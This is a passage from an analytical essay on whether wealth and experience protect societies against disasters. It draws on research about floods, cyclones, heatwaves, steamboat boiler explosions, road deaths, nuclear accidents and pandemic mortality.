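In two of the 45 pairs, the stronger event did less harm. The Danube's flow at Achleiten was 10,100 cubic metres a second in 2013, compared with 7,700 in 2002, yet flood damage in Germany and Austria fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. Between the floods, the two countries spent about €3.6 billion on protection, changed their building codes, and reorganised flood warnings so that federal states and neighbouring countries worked together. After a flood in 1995, Barcelona spent about €136 million on its drainage and installed real-time monitoring of rain and water levels. Its flood damage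 fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018.

Both successes combined heavy construction with better warnings and better-organised government. All three countries are rich, so this is some evidence that money can buy protection against a flood larger than the previous one. But neither later flood was much stronger than the earlier one. The Danube's flow was 31 percent higher. Barcelona's later storm brought 45 millimetres of rain in 21 hours, compared with 38 millimetres in four hours in 1995. The later storm scored as more hazardous because more rain fell over a longer time, but drains struggle most with rain that falls fast, and by that measure the 1995 storm may have been worse.

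Preparation also worked less well for droughts than for floods. Kreibich and colleagues found that when vulnerability to floods fell, harm usually fell too, but they found no significant relation between vulnerability and harm for droughts. They suggest that drought measures often shift the harm elsewhere. Irrigation, for example, can save a farmer's crop but leave less drinking water for a town.

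The sample is small. Even if somewhat stronger and much stronger events were equally likely to do more harm than their predecessors, a split at least as lopsided as the one observed, in which six of the seven much stronger events did more harm, would occur by chance about one time in nine. The scores are also coarse, and the researchers assigned them by judgement, although several people checked each one. Jakarta's falls of 52 and 42 percent, for example, lie on either side of the rough line between a large change and a small one.

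A much stronger flood would be expected to do more harm than a weaker one, even in a well-prepared city. The comparison shows that preparation rarely made up for the extra force of the water, but it can't show how much harm preparation prevented. Kreibich and colleagues also didn't compare rich places with poor ones.

### Separating income from experience

Other researchers have compared countries that differ in income and in how often a hazard strikes them. If wealth protects against hazards in general, a rich country that seldom has cyclones should withstand one about as well as an equally rich country that has them every year.

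Hsiang and Narita (2011), in *Adaptation to Cyclone Risk*, reconstructed the winds of all 6,712 tropical cyclones on record from 1950 to 2008 to estimate the cyclone winds in each of 233 countries every year. They used each country's average over the whole period to measure how accustomed it was to cyclones. They then estimated how steeply losses rise with wind speed, and how much that slope depends on a country's average winds and on its income per head in 1970.

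In a country with almost no cyclones, each extra metre per second of wind raised the death rate by about 17 percent. In the regression that included both experience and income, each extra metre per second of average wind, the measure of experience, reduced this increase by about 0.5 percentage points, and each doubling of income reduced it by about 1.2 points. Japan's average wind is more than 20 metres per second, so its experience should reduce the increase by about 10 points, while a tenfold rise in income would reduce it by only about 4. Among equally experienced countries, higher income helped, but the most experienced countries gained more from experience than most countries could gain from income.

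The results for economic damage were less clear. Hsiang and Narita found that income made a significant difference but experience didn't when they measured storms by wind speed, and the reverse when they measured them by energy released. They took their losses from EM-DAT, which leaves out events where defences prevented a disaster. Only a few countries, in East Asia and among small islands, have very high average winds, so the figure for a country like Japan rests on few cases.

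Hsiang and Narita also estimated that if cyclones became slightly stronger in a country with little experience of them, new protection would remove only about 3 percent of the added losses. They don't regard this as a failure to learn, because extra protection quickly becomes expensive and, in their model, a country already buys as much as its present risk justifies. On this account, the protection people buy with their wealth depends on the danger they expect.

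*Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention* (Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper, 2011) found that earthquakes kill fewer people in countries that often have strong ones. The working-paper version, which covers deaths from 1960 to 2005, found this after controlling for each earthquake's strength and location. The reduction in deaths was larger in rich countries, because poor countries have more urgent uses for the money that safe construction requires. Wealth therefore seems to protect people best where experience has given the government a reason to spend it on safety.

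Plümper and Neumayer (2011) explain in *From the Political Economy Newsletter* that the reason is largely political. A buyer can't easily tell whether a finished house will withstand an earthquake, so builders have little incentive to make it safe, and governments have to enforce building codes. Where earthquakes are rare, voters see the codes as a needless expense. Most buildings in Japan are earthquake-proof, while few politicians in Spain have given earthquakes any thought, although the country could afford to prepare for them.

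In 2009 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, killed almost 300 people and did about $2.5 billion of damage. Neumayer, Plümper and Barthel (2012), in *The Political Economy of Natural Disaster Damage*, report that in Japan no earthquake of that strength or less had done more than $586 million of damage. The comparison is rough, because damage also depends on an earthquake's depth and its distance from towns.

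Neumayer and colleagues also tested the idea on Munich Re's records of losses between 1980 and 2008. They used quantile regression, which estimates the effect of a factor separately for small and large losses. Very small losses were close to random. Among the largest earthquake losses, a country with 10 percent more earthquake activity lost about 2.5 percent less, compared with 0.8 percent less among fairly small losses. Once they allowed for the size of the economy, income per head had no consistent effect on damage from earthquakes or cyclones. Higher income was associated with lower flood damage, but only in the lower half of the range of losses.

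These studies can't fully separate knowing about a hazard from having a reason to spend money on it, because countries that are often struck have both. The difference matters for novel hazards. Engineers in Spain know how to build an earthquake-proof house, but this knowledge protects few people there because hardly anyone expects to need it. People would probably be just as indifferent to a warning, based only on theory, about a danger that has never occurred.

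### The European heatwave of 2003

The effects of income and experience are easiest to compare for heat, because some cities have hot summers every year and others almost never do. In *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change accounting for adaptation costs and benefits*, Carleton and colleagues (2022) used death records from regions within 40 countries to estimate how mortality changes with temperature. Very cold and very hot days both raise the death rate, especially among older people. The increase is smaller in richer places and in places used to such temperatures, where people have, for example, good heating or air conditioning. With high emissions, they project that climate change will cause an additional 73 deaths per 100,000 people in 2100. Without adaptation to the changing climate, the figure would be 104, so adaptation prevents a little under a third of the deaths.

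Western Europe was wealthy in August 2003 but had little experience of the extreme heat that came that month. Jean-Marie Robine and colleagues (2008), in *Death toll exceeded 70,000 in Europe during the summer of 2003*, estimated more than 70,000 additional deaths across the continent that summer. France had nearly 15,000 additional deaths within about three weeks of August. Many of the dead were old people living alone in city flats without air conditioning. France had good hospitals and universal health insurance, but it had no national plan for heat. Officials understood the scale of the disaster only when hospitals and undertakers were already overwhelmed.

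The next year France introduced a heat plan with temperature thresholds for warnings and registers of isolated older people. Its first serious test was the heat wave of July 2006. Anne Fouillet and colleagues (2008), in *Has the impact of heat waves on mortality changed in France since the European heat wave of summer 2003?*, estimated from the temperatures that about 6,450 extra people would have died if nothing had changed since 2003, but only about 2,065 did. The plan was not responsible for all of the improvement, because people had also become more aware of the danger. Still, the drop was large and took only three years, which suggests that a rich country can learn quickly after a first failure when it knows what went wrong.

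Heat deaths in later summers show that Europe's learning was incomplete. Researchers in Barcelona estimated that heat killed more than 61,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2022. That estimate comes from a model of how deaths vary with temperature, while the figure for 2003 is excess mortality, so the two aren't directly comparable. In *Heat-related mortality in Europe during 2023 and the role of adaptation in protecting health*, Elisa Gallo and colleagues (2024) estimated that heat killed about 47,700 people in 2023, and that the toll would have been 80 percent higher if Europeans had been as vulnerable as they were at the start of the century. Europe had also grown richer since then, so not all of the gain came from experience.

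Differences between climates also suggest that experience matters. *Global, regional, and national burden of heatwave-related mortality from 1990 to 2019* found the highest death rates from heatwaves in polar and alpine climates and the lowest in the tropics, where the rates also fell the most. Low-income countries had the largest fall in the death rate from heatwaves, but the share of their deaths that heatwaves caused rose slightly. Age accounts for some of this, since rich countries have more old people, who are the most likely to die of heat. Poor countries also fail to record many heat deaths, so the comparison by income is less reliable than the comparison by climate.

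The summer of 2003 also brought a severe drought to Europe, which Kreibich and colleagues pair with the drought of 2015. By 2015, European governments had drawn up drought plans, and many reservoirs were full until the beginning of summer. Losses fell from €17.1 billion in the first drought to €2.2 billion in the second, although the second covered more of the continent. As in the Jakarta pair, however, the second event was less severe.

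### The levee effect

Protection against ordinary events can make rare extreme ones worse, a pattern known as the levee effect. When a levee keeps a plain dry for decades, people build houses and factories there, and if the levee fails, the water reaches far more buildings than it would have if the levee had never been built.

Suppose a town has 1,000 houses beside a river. An ordinary flood ruins 100 of them once every ten years, and an extreme flood ruins half the town once a century, so the average loss is 15 houses a year. The town then builds a levee that stops every ordinary flood, and the average loss drops to 5 houses a year. But the dry land attracts newcomers. Once the town has 3,000 houses, an extreme flood ruins 1,500 of them, and the average loss is 15 a year again. If the town keeps growing, the levee will have increased its average loss. Even so, each household's chance of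 losing its home has fallen from 1.5 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The town's losses now come all at once, perhaps after a century with no recorded floods.

Neumayer and colleagues think Hurricane Katrina, which broke the levees of New Orleans in 2005, followed this pattern. It did about four times as much damage as the next costliest hurricane between 1980 and 2011. Kreibich and colleagues point out that reservoirs can have a similar effect, because a secure water supply encourages farming that then needs more water. It is harder to establish how much of the growth behind a levee is due to the levee, since people also settle beside rivers for jobs and trade. In Hallegatte's general model of economic growth, rational decisions about protection lead to larger disasters, so such disasters don't imply that anyone made a mistake.

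Japan is richer and better prepared for earthquakes than almost any other country, and most of its buildings withstood the earthquake of March 2011. The tsunami that followed caused most of the deaths and damage. Large tsunamis had struck that coast before, and earlier generations had put up stones warning people not to build below a certain height. The danger had been familiar once, but it came too rarely for most towns to keep paying for protection. The small town of Fudai was an exception. Its mayor had a sea wall about 16 metres high built in the 1960s and was ridiculed for wasting public money, but in 2011 the wall protected the town's 3,000 inhabitants.

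Familiarity can therefore fade, whatever a country's income. UNISDR found that in Haiti, a poor country where major earthquakes are rare, low awareness made proper planning and building codes even less likely. It also warned that economic growth may increase earthquake deaths in such places if cities grow faster than buildings improve.

### From larger events to new kinds of event

Every hazard in these studies was of a kind people already understood. Residents of Malmö knew what floodwater does to a basement, and doctors knew in 2003 how heat kills. The studies are therefore only a partial substitute for evidence on new kinds of hazard, and they err in different directions.

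In one respect, these studies probably make wealth look more protective than it would be against a new kind of hazard. When a flood overtops a levee, warning systems and rescue boats are still the right equipment, even if there aren't enough of them. Against a new virus, or the failure of a technology that nobody has seen fail before, a country may have no suitable equipment. Preparing for the last disaster should also do more harm against a new hazard, because no past disaster was of the same kind.

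In another respect, the studies are unfair to Wildavsky, whose case for wealth relied on resources such as laboratories and inventive industries. Those resources add little during a flood, so a study of floods leaves out the way wealth may help most against new hazards.

Societies probably also learn more slowly about new hazards than familiar ones. France could write a heat plan within a year because it already knew the cause of death and the remedy. When AIDS appeared, researchers needed about two years to identify the virus and more than a decade to find drugs that controlled it. Three years of learning after a heatwave is probably close to the shortest adaptation lag a rich country can expect.

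Floods and heatwaves also end on their own and leave most of the world unharmed. Rescue teams can come from the next province, and the undamaged part of the economy pays for the rebuilding. All 45 places that Kreibich and colleagues studied survived the earlier disaster and then had time, 16 years on average, to prepare for the later one.

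## How deaths from new technologies rose and fell

Boiler explosions, car crashes and reactor meltdowns were once new hazards, unlike floods and heatwaves, and researchers can trace the death rates for some of them almost from the beginning.

In *What causes nations to recover from disasters?*, Tselios and Tompkins (2018) made the broadest comparison of natural and technological hazards. They ran the same regressions on both, using EM-DAT records for 175 countries from 1960 to 2015. They counted as victims everyone killed, injured, made homeless or left in need of emergency help, and they held the number of disasters constant. For natural disasters, a country twice as rich as another had about half as many victims in a year. For technological disasters, the difference was about 1.5 percent, far too small to distinguish from chance. When they added country fixed effects, which compare each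 country with itself over time, the number of victims of technological disasters rose slightly with income, but this effect was also indistinguishable from zero.

This result is weak evidence on whether wealth protects against novel hazards, because EM-DAT's technological disasters are mostly transport and industrial accidents, such as train crashes, factory fires and sinking ferries. People have been drowning in overloaded boats for thousands of years, and almost nothing in the category was new to the people it killed.

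A null result can also come from two effects that cancel out. Suppose a country's income doubles, people travel twice as far, and each kilometre becomes half as dangerous. The death toll stays the same even though travel is safer. Tselios and Tompkins controlled for the size of the workforce but had no measure of flights, rail journeys or chemical plants, so they could not separate exposure from vulnerability. Their tables show which estimates are significant but give no margins of error, so it is unclear how large a benefit could still be consistent with the data.

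Natural disasters also had far more victims, about 11,600 in a typical country and year with such disasters, compared with about 160 for technological disasters. Most of the 11,600 survived but needed help, so part of the benefit of higher income may be that richer families can find their own shelter after a flood, which matters less in a plane crash.

Tselios and Tompkins's follow-up, *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, examined whether a country had any recorded disaster in a given year. Higher income made a disaster less likely, but the relationship was weaker and less consistent for technological disasters, which depended more on population density. Wealth therefore probably protects people partly by keeping some accidents, like some storms, from becoming large enough to enter the database. Reporting may also distort these results. Countries with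 more political freedom and freer media had more recorded natural disasters, which is hard to explain unless censorship hides some elsewhere.

EM-DAT is especially unsuited to studying road deaths, because a crash that kills two people is too small to be included. Studying one technology at a time avoids some of these problems, since one can divide the deaths by how much people used the technology.

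### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats reached the rivers of the American interior in 1811, and their boilers often exploded. Philadelphia's city council investigated an explosion as early as 1817, according to a U.S. Department of Defense history, but no regulation followed. In 1824 a Supreme Court ruling broke a steamboat monopoly and gave Congress the power to regulate steamboats. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, describes how the ruling set off a boom in boat building and more boats exploded, but Congress was not yet ready to regulate them.

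*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) combines a corrected list of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled each year. Adding up its annual figures gives the following death rates.

| Years | Deaths from boiler explosions | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 88 | 196 |
| 1830–1834 | 301 | 270 |
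| 1835–1839 | 679 | 249 |
| 1840–1844 | 292 | 71 |
| 1845–1852 | 1,191 | 99 |
| 1853–1860 | 578 | 28 |

The death rate peaked in 1830, but the number of deaths peaked in 1838, when explosions killed 282 people. The peaks differ because travel grew about 55-fold between 1825 and 1860. Newspaper readers in 1850, when 256 people died, could reasonably have thought the problem was as bad as ever, although travel was much safer per mile than in the 1830s.

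Boiler explosions happened mostly at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, but the crew kept the fires burning to save time. The water level fell, the exposed metal overheated and weakened, and the boiler burst. Rivermen knew from experience that low water in the boiler was dangerous, but they didn't know why. A popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Some of the engineers who ran the boilers had apprenticed for only three months.

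After a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed some 60 people in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study boiler explosions. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions. But the institute printed only 500 copies of its report, and few people on the rivers read it. More than a decade later, in 1849, the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

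Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded and killed 151 people. The law required inspections but gave inspectors no criteria, and their only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. A much stronger law in 1852 required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Inspectors also licensed engineers, and owners had to provide a steady supply of water to the boiler and a locked safety valve.

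Langlois and colleagues estimated that the 1852 law cut explosions per mile by about 65 percent, on top of a steady decline that had begun long before. When they repeated the analysis as if the law had taken effect in other years, the result was strongest for the true date. The law may not explain the whole drop, because owners had begun to fit independent water pumps, glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends in the years just before 1852. If the earlier trend had continued, the explosion rate in 1853 would have been more than four times the actual rate, but in 1860 it would have been less than twice as high. On this estimate, much of the law's effect was to bring safety improvements forward by several years.

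They found no significant effect from the 1838 law, which is plausible given how weak it was. Still, explosions per mile more than halved between 1838 and 1839 and did not return to their old level. The standard western steamboat engine also matured at about this time, and we cannot tell from the data whether the law or the engine mattered more.

In a letter printed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a supporter of the 1852 law wrote that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the law's first seven months, compared with more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. Langlois and colleagues count only 238 deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the letter's figure probably included fires and collisions. The law did less about those dangers. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* reported 474 deaths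 from steamboat accidents of all kinds that year, 80 of them from boiler explosions.

Rising income can't explain much of this decline. American income per head grew by about two thirds between 1820 and 1860, while deaths per mile from explosions fell by 86 percent between the late 1820s and the 1850s. Even at the steepest elasticity that Toya and Skidmore found for disaster deaths, this growth would have cut the death rate by only a little over half. Wealth probably played some part. Western boats had crude engines because capital and skilled labour were scarce on the frontier, and a richer region might have bought better ones sooner.

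### Motor vehicles

Cars became safer per mile for most of the twentieth century, but people drove so much more that deaths kept rising. American cars killed 182 people per billion vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s, 55 in 1967 and 26 in 1987, according to National Safety Council figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce. Annual deaths peaked in 1972, at almost 55,000.

Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, showed how these two trends combine to produce an inverted U. The number of road deaths per person is the number of vehicles per person times the number of deaths per vehicle:

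deaths / population = (vehicles / population) × (deaths / vehicles)

Estimates based on data from 88 countries between 1963 and 1999 suggest that road deaths per person rise with income in poorer countries and fall with it in the richest. At an income of about $3,000 a head (in 1985 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices), a 10 percent rise in income brings about 10 percent more vehicles per person and 8 percent fewer deaths per vehicle, so road deaths per person rise by about 2 percent. In the richest countries, the same rise in income brings only about 2 percent more vehicles per person and 11 percent fewer deaths per vehicle, so road deaths per person fall by about 9 percent. Deaths per vehicle fall partly because people who used to walk beside traffic now travel in cars, where they are less likely to die in a crash.

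Kopits and Cropper put the turning point at an income of about $8,600 per person. Resources' *Traffic Death Around the World* compares this to the income of most European countries in the early 1970s. The estimate fell to $6,100 when they assumed that every region shared the same trend over time, and ranged from $4,800 to $10,800 when they fitted a simple curve.

The timing of the turn also gives reason to doubt that income itself causes it. Road deaths per person began to fall in most rich countries within a few years of each other, in the early 1970s, although the United States was then much richer than Italy. If deaths fell once a country reached a certain income, they should have started falling in the United States long before they did in Italy. Several events of those years could explain the shared timing, including the 1973 oil crisis, which reduced driving and led governments to lower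 speed limits, and the first laws requiring people to wear seat belts.

*Why Have Traffic Fatalities Declined in Industrialised Countries?* (Kopits and Cropper, 2008) used data from 32 industrialised countries between 1963 and 2002 to separate the effect of income from the trend over time. From 1970 to 1999, deaths per kilometre driven fell by an average of 86 percent among pedestrians and cyclists and 76 percent among people in vehicles. With the trend accounted for, higher income had no significant effect on deaths among people in vehicles. The trend alone accounted for a fall in those deaths of more than 4 percent a year, or about 72 percent over the period, nearly the whole decline. Higher income did reduce pedestrian deaths, until income reached about $20,700 a head in 1996 prices, but the trend over time was strong for pedestrians too.

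A time trend shows only that something improved everywhere at once, so Kopits and Cropper looked for possible causes. People aged 15 to 24 have the most crashes, and their share of the driving-age population fell by 20 to 40 percent in many countries. This could account for nearly 30 percent of the fall in deaths per kilometre among people in vehicles, a part of the decline that had nothing to do with learning about cars. Less alcohol abuse and more doctors also helped. Most of these improvements became easier as countries grew richer, so income may matter more than the regression suggests, but its effect depends on choices that a rich country can fail to make.

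Knowledge about safety has spread around the world much faster than improvements in safety. Between 1975 and 1998, road deaths per person more than tripled in Colombia and China while falling by 63 percent in Canada, even though engineers had known about seat belts and crash barriers for decades. Kopits and Cropper's 2003 study found that, at a given income, the death rate was rising over time in India, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa and falling in rich countries. Countries that adopted cars late did not automatically benefit from other countries' experience, because they still had to build better roads and enforce traffic rules, which takes money and state capacity.

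They forecast about 1.2 million road deaths worldwide in 2020, with rates of 7.8 per 100,000 people in high-income countries and 19 in the rest. This was close to the World Health Organization's estimates for 2021, which were 1.19 million deaths and rates of about 8 per 100,000 people in high-income countries and 21 in low-income ones. More than a century after the car appeared, most people still live in countries with road death rates that rich countries used to have.

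### Nuclear power

The Soviet Union connected the first nuclear plant to a public grid in 1954. Nuclear power has no curve of yearly deaths comparable to those for boilers and cars, because almost all the known harm comes from a few accidents.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. About half the reactor core melted, but the heavy building around it held, and nobody is known to have died from the radiation. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, where the operators had also cut back the cooling before realising their mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had written a memo warning that this could happen again, but the company did not pass the warning on to other plants in time. Although the United States was one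 of the richest countries in the world, it had not acted on the lesson from Davis-Besse. After 1979, American power companies set up an institute to share accident reports and inspect each other's plants.

The Soviet Union had a worse version of the same problem. In 1983, Soviet engineers noticed that in one reactor design, the control rods meant to stop the reaction could briefly speed it up. Nobody made sure that the operators at Chernobyl understood this flaw, which helped cause the worst nuclear accident in history in 1986. Chernobyl also lacked a strong containment building like the one that had held at Three Mile Island. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months. In 2005, United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual cancer deaths among the people most exposed, and some estimates are several times higher. Even so, nuclear power has killed far fewer people per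 unit of electricity than coal, mainly because burning coal pollutes the air.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi is a useful test of whether wealth protects against new hazards, because Japan was rich, technically advanced and used to earthquakes. The reactors shut down when the earthquake struck, and diesel generators started up to keep them cool. The operator had prepared the plant for waves of about 6 metres, but less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the generators. Three reactor cores melted over the following days. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, while more than 2,000 people in Fukushima prefecture, most of them elderly, died from the strain of being evacuated and living in shelters.

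In 2008 the company's own engineers used a government assessment of earthquake risk to calculate that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible. Managers asked for further study instead of building higher defences. The Onagawa plant, further north, was closer to the centre of the earthquake and faced waves of a similar height. Its builders had put it about 14 metres above the sea, largely because one engineer insisted on allowing for tsunamis that had struck the coast centuries before. Onagawa shut down safely, and several hundred people from nearby villages took shelter there.

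Both plants were in Japan, so wealth cannot explain the difference between them. Japan had the money to protect Fukushima Daiichi, just as it had the money for sea walls like Fudai's, but the plant's managers did not take a warning based on calculation seriously enough to spend it.

Regulators learned a more general lesson from Fukushima. They required American plants to acquire portable pumps and generators that crews can connect whatever has caused the loss of power, and the industry stored spare sets at two regional centres. This is resilience in Wildavsky's sense, but the industry bought the equipment only after a meltdown in another country.

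### Wealth, time and accidents

The three technologies took very different lengths of time to control. What counts as control is partly a matter of judgement, and the table dates it from when yearly deaths began a large and lasting fall.

| Technology | In use from | Year of most deaths | Lasting fall from | Adaptation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers on western steamboats | 1811 | 1838 | 1853 | About 40 years |
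| Cars in the United States | 1890s | 1972 | 1973 | About 80 years |
| Nuclear power worldwide | 1954 | 1986 | Unclear | Unknown |

Nuclear power has no date in the last two columns because major accidents are rare. Twenty-five years passed between Chernobyl and Fukushima, so a decade or two without a major accident is little evidence that the hazard is under control.

Car deaths in the United States took twice as long to bring under control as steamboat deaths, even though the country was many times richer by the end. Wealth evidently doesn't guarantee quick control. It may even have delayed it, since richer people bought more cars, and the extra driving cancelled out the gains in safety until the 1970s. An observer in 1937 or 1957 could have seen deaths per mile falling for decades and still have had no idea when total deaths would start to fall.

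For boilers, accumulated accidents explain more than income does. Inventors and boatbuilders worked by trial and error, and nearly every move by Congress followed a particular explosion. But accidents helped only when somebody studied them and passed on the result, as the Franklin Institute's 500 copies and the Davis-Besse memo both show. Time matters mainly because it takes time for accidents to accumulate and for people to study them and share what they learn.

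Statistics can't fully separate the three explanations, because income, years of use and the number of past accidents rise together in almost every country. The poor countries that adopted cars late come closest to a natural experiment. They could learn from decades of accidents elsewhere but had little money, and their death rates rose. Canada and Sweden had both experience and money, and their death rates fell. I would not put much weight on any exact estimate of how much each factor contributed, but the pattern suggests that people learn from experience what to do, and that wealth and state capacity determine whether they can do it.

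### Hazards that allow no practice

These histories are a poor guide to some other technologies because they involve many failures, each small enough for society to survive and learn from. Between 1825 and 1852, about 250 boilers exploded on the western rivers, killing an average of roughly ten people each. The toll was terrible, but the country could absorb it, and every explosion left wreckage for investigators to examine and a public that wanted something done. Road crashes provide even more lessons. Wildavsky's case for trial and error depends on failures of this kind.

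If a technology's first failure killed everyone, people could not learn from accidents how to make it safer. Nuclear accidents are survivable, but there have been so few that engineers have to rely heavily on calculations about events that have never happened.

Survivors also see a biased sample. Suppose a society adopts five technologies, each with a one-in-five chance of destroying it. It has about a 33 percent chance of surviving all five. If it survives, its historians will see five new technologies that people learned to control, and they may conclude that new technologies are manageable. They would see the same record if the risk of destruction had been zero. A society's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that the next technology is safe.

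Slow hazards are harder to learn from, because people can learn from a failure only after it becomes visible. Mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos, typically appears decades after a person breathes in the fibres. Britain banned the last kinds of asbestos in 1999, but mesothelioma was still killing more than 2,000 people a year there two decades later. Rich countries were among the heaviest users of asbestos. By the time the deaths showed how dangerous it was, millions of people had been exposed, and money could not undo their exposure.

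A society can sometimes learn about a hazard without suffering a disaster. The Franklin Institute's researchers blew up boilers in a quarry where nobody would be hurt, and near misses can also teach people if they take them seriously. In January 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps needed for an explosion as it fell, and a weapons engineer who reviewed the accident later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. Someone else could have concluded from the same accident that the safety system worked, because the bomb did not explode.

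## Pandemics as a test of rich and poor countries

A pandemic brings one new pathogen to countries of every income within a few months. Researchers who study floods or boiler explosions have to compare different events in different places and decades, but epidemiologists can compare the effects of the same virus in Switzerland and Zambia in the same year. Pandemics are therefore close to a natural experiment on whether wealth protects countries in their first encounter with a hazard.

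COVID-19 is an imperfect test of whether wealth protects countries. In early 2020 the virus travelled with airline passengers, so it reached Milan, London and New York before most African capitals, and doctors in places it reached later knew more about how to treat patients. Rich countries also have older populations, and old people were much more likely to die of the disease. And countries affect one another, since a vaccine that a German company invents can save lives in Ghana.

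### Counting the dead

Official death counts make poor countries look far safer than rich ones. Kanokudom, Piamsa-nga and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Economic Factor, Percent Vaccination, Healthcare Quality, and Population Density*, compared confirmed COVID-19 deaths in 95 countries up to the end of 2023. High-income countries averaged 233 deaths per 100,000 people, and low-income countries averaged 6. Much of this gap comes from differences in the age of their populations and in record-keeping, rather than in how well countries protected people.

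Official counts of COVID-19 deaths depend on how many people a country tests, as Simonsen and Viboud (2021) explain in *A comprehensive look at the COVID-19 pandemic death toll*. Researchers can instead estimate how many people caught the virus and multiply by the share who die, but this requires antibody surveys, which many countries lack. The most trusted method is excess mortality. If a country expects 100,000 deaths in a year and has 112,000, its excess mortality is 12 percent. This figure includes people who died because hospitals were full and subtracts deaths that the pandemic prevented, such as road deaths during a lockdown. But the method requires countries to register deaths, and about 40 percent of the world's deaths in 2020 went unregistered.

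The *infection fatality ratio* is the share of infected people who die. The case fatality ratio counts only confirmed cases, so it looks worse where tests are scarce. For COVID-19, the infection fatality ratio rose steeply with age, from about 0.01 percent at age 25 to 0.4 percent at 55 and 15 percent at 85, according to *The SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a 2021 review.

Suppose COVID-19 infects a million people in a rich country, a fifth of them over 60. It kills 4 percent of those over 60 and 0.1 percent of the rest, or 8,800 people. It also infects a million people in a poor country, where only one in twenty is over 60. Hospitals there are worse, so the virus kills twice as large a share of each age group, 8 percent and 0.2 percent. But only 5,900 people die, because far fewer of those infected are over 60. If the rich country records three quarters of its COVID-19 deaths and the poor one records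 a tenth, the official figures are 6,600 and 590. The rich country then appears to have lost eleven times as many people, even though an infected person in the poor country was twice as likely to die as one of the same age in the rich country.

Researchers correct for age by *standardisation*: they apply each country's death rates by age to the same population. With the rich country's age mix, the poor country in the example would have had 17,600 deaths.

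The undercounting in the example is realistic. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that by the end of 2021 high-income countries had recorded about 75 percent of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 percent. Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries*, describe a study in Zambia of people who died with symptoms of COVID-19 and tested positive after death. The national registry listed only one in ten of them as COVID-19 deaths. Kenya registered fewer deaths from all causes in 2020 than in 2019, but it records only about two thirds of its deaths.

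In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), Watson, Barnsley and colleagues fitted a model of the epidemic to official death counts from 185 countries, excluding China. They then fitted it again to excess deaths, which for many poor countries were themselves model estimates. Dividing their totals by population gives these death rates from the start of the pandemic to 8 December 2021.

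| Income group | Official deaths per 10,000 people | Excess deaths per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 21 |
| Upper-middle | 20 | 41 |
| Lower-middle | 4 | 29 |
| Low | 0.6 | 16 |

Middle-income countries had the highest excess death rates, probably because many of them have a fair number of old people but not the hospitals of a rich country. The rate in low-income countries was about three quarters of that in high-income countries, although their populations were far younger.

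### The influenza of 1918

The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, and death rates seem to have depended heavily on income. Christopher Murray and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, calculated excess mortality for 1918–20 in places with reasonably complete death records. The places included 27 countries, 24 American states and 9 Indian provinces, according to CIDRAP News' *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* (2006). Excess mortality was 0.25 percent of the population in Wisconsin and 7.8 percent in the Central Provinces and Berar, in India. Income explained about half of the variation, and places with 10 percent higher income had 9 to 10 percent lower mortality. At that rate, doubling a country's income would roughly halve its pandemic deaths, whereas Toya and Skidmore's figures imply that it would prevent only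 about a tenth of deaths from natural disasters.

Doctors in 1918 had no effective vaccine against influenza and no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed it. Many of them thought a bacterium caused the disease. Wealth must therefore have protected people in ways that didn't depend on specific knowledge of the hazard. Murray and colleagues think it did so mostly through better nutrition, fewer other illnesses, better living conditions and basic nursing care. This is good evidence for Wildavsky's view that all-purpose resources protect people from dangers they don't understand.

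The size of the effect of income is less certain. India had a failed monsoon and food shortages in 1918, so influenza may not have caused all of its extra deaths. Death records are also imperfect. In *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, Chandra (2013) used population counts to estimate that Japan lost about 2 million people, while earlier researchers had put the toll at 257,000 to 481,000 based on death records. Poorer countries probably missed more deaths than richer ones, so better data might make the effect look larger.

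Murray and colleagues applied the 1918 relationship to 2004 incomes and predicted that a similar virus would kill 62 million people, 96 percent of them in developing countries. They predicted 297,000 deaths in the United States, while the American government's estimate was 1.9 million. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson thought the forecast for rich countries was rather optimistic. Michael Osterholm, who directs a centre for infectious disease research at the University of Minnesota, said that rich countries had almost no spare hospital capacity and imported most of their medicines. He said a severe pandemic could interrupt those supplies and leave rich countries with "1918 medical care". In the spring of 2020, many rich countries did run short of masks and protective gowns.

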